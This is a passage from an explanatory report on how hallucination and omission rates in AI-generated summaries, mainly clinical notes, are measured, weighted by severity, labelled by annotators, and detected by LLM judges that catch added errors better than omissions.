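| Newborn intensive care (AI) | Checklist field | 0.1 per 100 fields | 3.5 per 100 fields |
| Seven hospitals | Atomic content unit | 11.79% of units | No rate given |

The emergency department rate is nearly 29 times the primary care rate, but most of that gap comes from the units. A summary with many sentences has many chances to contain an error. If each sentence has a probability *p* of being hallucinated, and errors are independent, the probability that a summary of *n* sentences contains at least one is:

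*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At a hallucination rate of 1.47% per sentence, a 20-sentence summary has about a 26% chance of containing at least one hallucination. The primary care notes averaged 29 sentences, which would raise the chance to about 35%.

The formula can also convert a per-summary rate into a per-sentence rate. If the emergency department summaries had 20 sentences each, a rate of 42% per summary would correspond to about 2.7% per sentence, which is less than twice the primary care rate.

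Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because a noisy recording or a poor prompt can cause several in the same summary. This clustering lowers the share of summaries affected. At the same rate of 1.47% per sentence, the share of 20-sentence summaries with a hallucination could be as high as 29%, if no summary had more than one, or in theory as low as 1.5%, if every sentence in the faulty summaries was wrong. Researchers who have labelled every sentence can avoid this uncertainty by publishing both the per-sentence and per-summary rates.

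Rates per claim can mislead in the same way. The hospital tool's summaries had about 60 units each, so a rate of 11.79% means about seven flagged units in an average summary. If those errors were independent, almost every summary would contain at least one. The title of the Yesil Science article, however, suggests that the tool hallucinates 12% of the time.

Error rates converted to the same units can still be based on different definitions. Asgari and colleagues counted negations as hallucinations, so a note that recorded "no fever" for a patient with a fever would have raised their hallucination rate. In the emergency department study, the same mistake would have counted as an inaccuracy. Such differences are one reason *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a 2026 review of 21 sources, did not combine their results into an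 overall rate.

### How severity changes the picture

All the rates above give trivial and dangerous errors equal weight. Severity grades distinguish between them, usually by what could happen if nobody corrected the error.

Asgari and colleagues called an error "major" if it could change a patient's diagnosis or treatment. By that standard, 44% of hallucinations were major, compared with 16.7% of omissions. The researchers concluded that hallucinations were more likely to lead to harm. That is true of an individual error, but omissions were so much more common that the notes contained 286 major omissions and 84 major hallucinations. A developer could therefore have removed more major errors by reducing omissions.

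Two of their best prompts show how the choice of weights can decide which system looks safer. Each produced 25 notes:

| Major errors | Experiment 8 | Experiment 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinations | 1 | 2 |
| Omissions | 10 | 0 |

Experiment 8 is better if only hallucinations count. If omissions count too, Experiment 11 is better unless one major hallucination is worse than ten major omissions. A difference of one hallucination in 25 notes could easily be due to chance.

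A more detailed version of their scheme combines the likelihood of an error with its possible consequences, as safety assessments of medical devices do. Likelihood has five levels, from under 1% to over 90%, and consequences have five, from minor to catastrophic. The consequence level depends partly on how many patients an error could affect, so one patient's death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic". This scheme prevents a rare but deadly error from being hidden in an average over thousands of harmless sentences.

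In the emergency department study, an experienced physician graded GPT-4's errors from 0 (no potential for harm) to 7 (potential death). The average was 0.57. Hallucinations averaged 0.42, the lowest of the three types, compared with 0.67 for omissions and 0.70 for inaccuracies.

This seems to contradict the primary care result, where hallucinations were more serious than omissions. The results differ partly because only the primary care study counted negations as hallucinations. Also, many of the emergency department hallucinations were fairly routine additions, such as advice to return if symptoms got worse.

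The low average of 0.57 also obscures the worst error. GPT-4 filled a redaction with a diagnosis of vertigo, "likely due to a stroke", when the patient had a migraine. The physician scored this error 6, for potential severe permanent harm. Only two other errors scored 4 or more, and both were omissions: one summary left out that staff had activated the hospital's stroke emergency response, and another left out a patient's measured eye pressure. A hospital deciding whether to use the tool would learn more from these three cases than from the average.

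The neonatal study did not weight its errors, so a missing blood pressure range counted as much as a missing drug dose. This affects its main result, because vital signs accounted for 1,032 of the clinicians' 2,703 omissions but only 119 of the AI's 1,010. A clinician might reasonably leave a normal temperature out of a discharge summary. The gap was much smaller for medicines, with 489 omissions by the clinicians and 409 by the AI. Without vital signs and procedures, the clinicians would have had about 1.5 times as many omissions as the AI, rather than 2.7 times.

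Some newer studies report potential for harm rather than error rates. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* describes a ten-week trial at Stanford in which 11 hospital physicians used a tool based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers judged its summaries to have low potential for harm. That finding can't be converted into an error rate, because a summary with ten trivial mistakes and a summary with none would both get that rating.

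### Reporting the score

Readers can apply their own weights if the counts of major and minor errors are published for each type. They cannot do this with only a weighted total, because many mixtures of errors can produce the same total.

Readers also need to know how many times the researchers ran the model, because a score for one summary may not apply to the next, even for the same patient. When the Epic tool regenerated a summary, the new version had the same meaning as the old one in only 37.9% of 385 pairs, according to Yesil Science.

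For the summary of the pump meeting, a useful report could fit in a few lines:

> Four of the five sentences contain an error: one is incorrect, one confused, one fabricated and one out of context. The summary covers one of the five key facts and does not mention that the team made no decision. Two of the faulty sentences, those about the failed runs and the 500 units, could affect whether the buyer places an order.

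Readers who do not count out-of-context information as an error can recalculate the faithfulness score from this report, and buyers can skip the percentages and check the two most important sentences.

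## How reliably can people and models identify each type?

Error counts are only as good as the labels behind them, so researchers often give the same summaries to two or more annotators and measure how well they agree. The simplest measure is the percentage of items that get the same label. It can mislead when errors are rare, because two people who pass almost every sentence will agree about almost every sentence. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

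κ = (*p*_o − *p*_e) / (1 − *p*_e)

Here, *p*_o is the observed agreement and *p*_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each person uses each label.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower a score substantially. In one dataset in *CARE* (2026), which covers errors in medical summaries, two clinicians gave the same verdict on 218 of 228 sentences (96%). But one marked only 6 sentences as hallucinated and the other 12, so chance alone would produce 92% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.42. Both clinicians marked the same 4 sentences, out of 14 that at least one of them marked.

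Some researchers think kappa overcorrects in such cases. *Social Story Frames* (2025) reports high percentage agreement but a low kappa, and attributes the difference to the "kappa paradox", in which the estimate of chance agreement is too high because most ratings fall in one category. The two clinicians' low kappa is still informative, because they disagreed about most of the sentences that mattered. Publishing the counts, as *CARE* does, lets readers see this.

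Agreement usually falls as labels become more detailed, as it did for FRANK. In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), which covers answers to questions in Arabic, experts and independent reviewers agreed with a kappa of 0.92 on whether an answer contained a hallucination, 0.86 on the hallucination's broad type and 0.80 on its detailed type.

Training helps too. The 16 annotators for *LongNovel* all specialised in Chinese language and literature, and completed a trial round with feedback. Their kappa ranged from 0.82 for errors about time to 1.00 for numerical, relation and causal errors and for fabricated events. The perfect agreement on those four types suggests that the errors were fairly obvious, so it may not carry over to subtler ones.

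Crowd workers did much worse in *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which asked 124 of them to mark information that was incorrect, impossible to check or taken out of context. Only 24% passed the attention checks. Experts then examined 20 of the marked passages for each type and found that slightly over half contained no error.

### Errors that annotators let through

Annotators can agree and still be wrong, because they can all miss the same error, especially when they give one label to a whole summary. Under the usual strict rule, one unsupported sentence makes the summary unfaithful. *Averaging Bias* (Zhang, Feng and Zhou, 2026) tested whether people's labels follow that rule or depend on how much of the summary is right.

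Suppose a five-sentence summary of the pump meeting is accurate except for the figure "12 of 40 runs". If each accurate sentence scores 1 and the faulty one scores 0, the strict rule takes the minimum, 0. The average is 0.8, so someone judging by overall impression might call the summary faithful.

The benchmarks had no labels for individual sentences, so the researchers had five open-weight judge models label them. They then checked whether people's labels correlated better with the minimum or the average of the models' sentence labels. The average correlated better for all five judges on two of the four benchmarks, and for three of the five on the other two.

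The judges were far from perfect. When a person labelled a sample of the sentences, the judges disagreed with that person on 10% to 29% of them, depending on the judge and the benchmark. The researchers therefore looked for stronger cases, in which people had called a summary faithful but all five judges had flagged at least one sentence. An annotator reviewed the flagged sentences in up to 25 such summaries from each benchmark:

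| Benchmark | Share of "faithful" summaries flagged by all five judges | Flagged sentences confirmed as unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 2% | 10 of 13 (77%) |
| AggreFact-Other | 40% | 22 of 28 (79%) |
| DiverSumm | 7% | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| HaluEval | 14% | 24 of 27 (89%) |

The confirmed errors included invented content, swapped names, overstatements and wrong attributions. Some were only website text that had ended up in a summary, especially in HaluEval. The samples are small, and the method finds only errors that all five judges caught.

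The researchers call this tendency "averaging bias", but the correlations do not show that people knowingly tolerate a few errors. People who overlook errors at random would produce much the same pattern, since one bad sentence is easier to miss than three. Either way, the remedy is to have annotators label each sentence or claim separately.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in a different dataset. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, they rechecked 500 summaries that earlier annotators had labelled consistent with their sources. A language model suggested possible errors, and the researchers reviewed them and confirmed errors in 128 of the 500 summaries.

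Such mistakes distort tests of judge models. If the official label for a summary is "faithful" and a judge correctly finds an error in it, the test counts the judge's answer as wrong. A judge that overlooks the same errors as the annotators can therefore score higher than a more accurate one.

### Judges notice additions better than omissions

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) used clinical notes to measure a more specific weakness in judge models. They needed pairs of notes that differed by exactly one error. They could not use clinicians' own notes as the standard, because all 98 they checked differed from the transcript in at least one important way.

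The researchers therefore built the pairs from a list of the facts in each transcript, which one model wrote and other models checked. They used the list to repair the clinician's note, then made a copy of the repaired note with one change. The change removed a fact in 298 of the 500 pairs and added or altered something in the other 202.

They tested eight versions of a judge, which combined three choices: whether to check only for unsupported claims or also for missing ones, whether to give a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and whether to ask once or eight times. The main measure was how often the judge rated the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing would score 0.5.

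On added or altered content, the eight versions scored between 0.79 and 0.94. On omissions, they scored between 0.50 and 0.63. Other kinds of judge had the same weakness, including the one that the researchers use in their own commercial evaluations:

| Judge | Added or altered content | Omitted content |
|---|---|---|
| Checks support only, yes or no, asked once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Checks support and completeness, scores, asked eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |
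| The researchers' commercial judge | 0.886 | 0.518 |
| G-Eval, which scores several general qualities | 0.890 | 0.568 |
| Checklist of about 25 items from the transcript | 0.744 | 0.647 |

Even these scores overstate how well the judges would do in practice, because a hospital checking a note has no error-free version to compare it with. On single notes, the best of the eight versions flagged 8.3% of those with an omission and 6.5% of those without one. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on completeness raised the share of notes with omissions that were flagged to about 40%, but the judge then also flagged 32% of the notes without one.

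Judges did worst at detecting an omitted fact when the note still stated it elsewhere. The best version scored only 0.526 in these cases, though it is debatable whether they count as omissions, since a careful reader could still find the fact. But it also did poorly when the fact was completely absent, scoring 0.690.

The difficulty also appears outside medicine. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), GPT-5.1 reviewed answer keys that either included a wrong item or left out a right one. In one version, it had all 15 candidate words and a mechanical rule for deciding which belonged, so it could have found any omission by checking each word. It reliably detected wrong inclusions, but it reported real omissions no more often than it proposed the same additions to a complete key.

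Human reviewers may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study of a different task, in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The doctors caught only about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the factual errors.

### Turning an omission into something to check

Fox and colleagues, like Karkehabadi and colleagues, explain the gap by noting that an omission leaves no text to inspect. A judge has nothing specific to look for when asked "Is anything missing from this summary?" but can look for a particular statement when asked "Does the summary say that the team made no decision?"

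Two methods used this idea. In the first, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another removes weak items and grades the rest by importance. The judge then looks for each remaining fact in the note. The second method does everything in one prompt, which came from an automated prompt search in an earlier experiment. The prompt did only slightly better than guessing in that experiment, but it worked once the researchers let the model reason at enough length to go through the list.

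| Method | Notes with an omission that it flagged | Clean notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight original judges that scored notes | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate list, then a check of each fact | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| List and checks in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The single prompt caught more omissions at about a tenth of the cost, but the first method's flags show which fact is missing and how important it is. Both methods are far from reliable, since even the single prompt missed almost two-thirds of the notes with an omission.

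The first method may have had an unfair advantage because it resembles the way the researchers built the test. They respond that a simpler fact-listing method with entirely separate prompts was about as good at telling the paired notes apart. One of the researchers, a doctor, also reviewed ten notes on which the first method and the best original judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and agreed with the first method every time. The thresholds did not transfer to real notes from commercial scribes, so a hospital would have to set its own.

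Checking a summary against a long list of facts also requires deciding which omissions matter. The simpler method checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of clean notes, because no sensible note contains them all. Lin and colleagues' detector avoids this by learning from clinicians' past choices. It takes under 20 seconds and costs 3 to 13 US cents per summary, about a sixth of the cost of having a judge model score every sentence in the record.

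### Finding each error separately

A judge that correctly calls a summary unfaithful may do so for the wrong reason. To test for this, Peisakhovsky and colleagues asked four models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B) to describe every error in each of about 1,400 summaries. They then compared the descriptions with a list of errors that people had checked.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best. It found 67% of the errors, and 66% of the errors it reported were real. Models missed more faulty summaries when asked only for a yes-or-no answer on whether the summary was consistent than when asked to list every error, perhaps because making a list forced them to read more carefully.

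The models often reported missing details as errors, although they were instructed to check only what the summary contained. This is compatible with the finding that judges fail to detect omissions. Any summary leaves out a great deal, so a model can always name something that is missing, but the clinical test required it to distinguish notes with important gaps from notes without them.

The models most often missed errors in which the summary added true information that wasn't in the article. For example, one article says that a Japanese spacecraft landed on an asteroid, and the summary adds the asteroid's correct name, Ryugu. When the researchers replaced true additions that GPT-4o had missed with false ones, it caught 88.1% of the false ones. The model was apparently checking the summary against its own knowledge as well as against the article.

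A judge with this habit will undercount fabricated information, because the definition used here includes true additions. It should be better at catching the most harmful invented details, although it could miss a plausible guess about a private meeting, which would not conflict with the model's knowledge.

### Why some types are easier to detect

What a detector can find depends on what it compares. An extreme example comes from Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, whose method never reads the source. It ranks tokens by how common they are in Wikipedia and converts each rank *r* into an expected probability:

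*f*(*r*) = *C* / (*r* + *q*)^*s*

The constants *q* and *s* set the shape of the curve, and *C* sets its scale. The method combines this figure with the probability a language model gives the token in its context, and uses the result to score a passage. It takes about 2.6 microseconds per token on an ordinary processor.

On FRANK's summaries, this method scored 0.646 at detecting names and other items absent from the article, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.562 on swapped names. It could not distinguish wrong pronouns or wrong links between sentences from accurate text.

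One would expect this from a method based on word frequency. An invented name such as "Turin" is often a fairly rare word, and the method measures rarity. But "Dana asked for a second supplier" uses words just as common as those in the correct sentence, which names Marco. Changing "he" to "she", or reversing two events, also hardly affects how common the words are.

The pattern changed somewhat when the researchers scored only the names, dates and numbers in each passage. Wrong links scored 0.579 and absent items 0.559, while wrong pronouns still scored below 0.5. All these results are weak, and the researchers recommend the method only as a quick first filter before a slower check against the source.

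Pagnoni and colleagues also found, in 2021, that how well automatic methods detected errors depended on the type of error. ROUGE, which counts matching words, was best at detecting content that was not in the article but poor at detecting wrong verbs and names. Two methods that generated questions from the summary and answered them from the article failed to detect errors in pronouns and in links between statements, possibly because their questions were mostly about names. The best method for those errors checked the grammatical relations between words.

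Added information was also the easiest type to detect in *TofuEval* (2024), which tested detectors on summaries of interviews and meetings. The paper suggests that unfamiliar names and events make such errors easier to spot. The other types included remarks linked to the wrong person, opinions stated as fact and changes such as "could" to "has". These are mostly confused or out-of-context information. GPT-4 caught a smaller share of errors of every type than specialised detectors did.

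However, GPT-4 had the best *balanced accuracy* in six of eight comparisons. This measure averages the share of faulty text that a detector catches and the share of accurate text that it passes, so the specialised detectors must have caught more errors partly by wrongly flagging more of the accurate sentences. GPT-4 is now obsolete, but this trade-off still matters when choosing a detector.

### Does it help to name the error types?

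A model judge might do better if its instructions list the possible errors. Xu and colleagues tried this in 2024 with five types: wrong verbs, wrong names, wrong circumstances, wrong references and additions. GPT-3.5 Turbo's average score across five kinds of text rose from 56.5 with a plain question to 58.1 with the list. It reached 59.9 when the model also checked the summary in sections of about 30 words, but part of that gain may come from the shorter sections.

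The list helped with news articles but lowered the score on summaries of dialogue from 66.9 to 62.8, a difference that matters for meetings and is not visible in the average. GPT-4o scored 74.6 on the same dialogues with the same list, so changing the model made much more difference than changing the instructions.

The models weren't good at assigning error types, even when they had the type names. On faulty dialogue summaries, GPT-4o named at least one correct type 76.3% of the time but matched the human annotators' full set of types only 9.8% of the time. Its results also varied greatly by type. Its F1 score, which rewards finding errors and penalises false reports, was 60.4 for wrong names and 10.0 for wrong references.

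### What newer judges achieve

Later models and specially trained checkers have improved on these results. In 2024, *FaithBench* found that detectors were only about 50% accurate on its deliberately difficult summaries. In 2025, Tamber and colleagues reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% with o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, and 79.5% with GPT-4o. Their results are not directly comparable with the 50% figure, because they excluded the summaries labelled benign or questionable, which are probably the hardest to judge.

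Training on examples of each type can help even more. Bai and colleagues trained two checkers, which averaged 90.9% and 92.3% accuracy across six error types and "no error", compared with 64.7% for GPT-4o. They correctly labelled 95.3% and 100% of the coreference errors, and 86.7% and 88.9% of the wrong links between sentences. They did worst on circumstance errors, at 79.3% and 87.5%. Coreference errors and wrong links may therefore be inherently less difficult to identify than the older results suggest.

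However, Bai and colleagues planted errors in their test data in much the same way as in their training data, and their approach did less well on the naturally occurring errors in FRANK. Confused information in conversations is also still difficult for general-purpose models to identify, as GPT-5's results in *DIAL-SUMMER* showed.

Newer models also seem to detect omissions somewhat better. When Fox and colleagues repeated part of their test with a judge from Google's Gemini family, one version flagged about 20% of notes with an omission and at most 3.6% of clean ones, without being given a list of facts. Unlike the original judges, this model could reason before answering, so the improvement may come from the reasoning rather than the model. In the paired comparison, it still did worse on omissions, scoring at most 0.68, than on added or altered content, where it scored at least 0.95.
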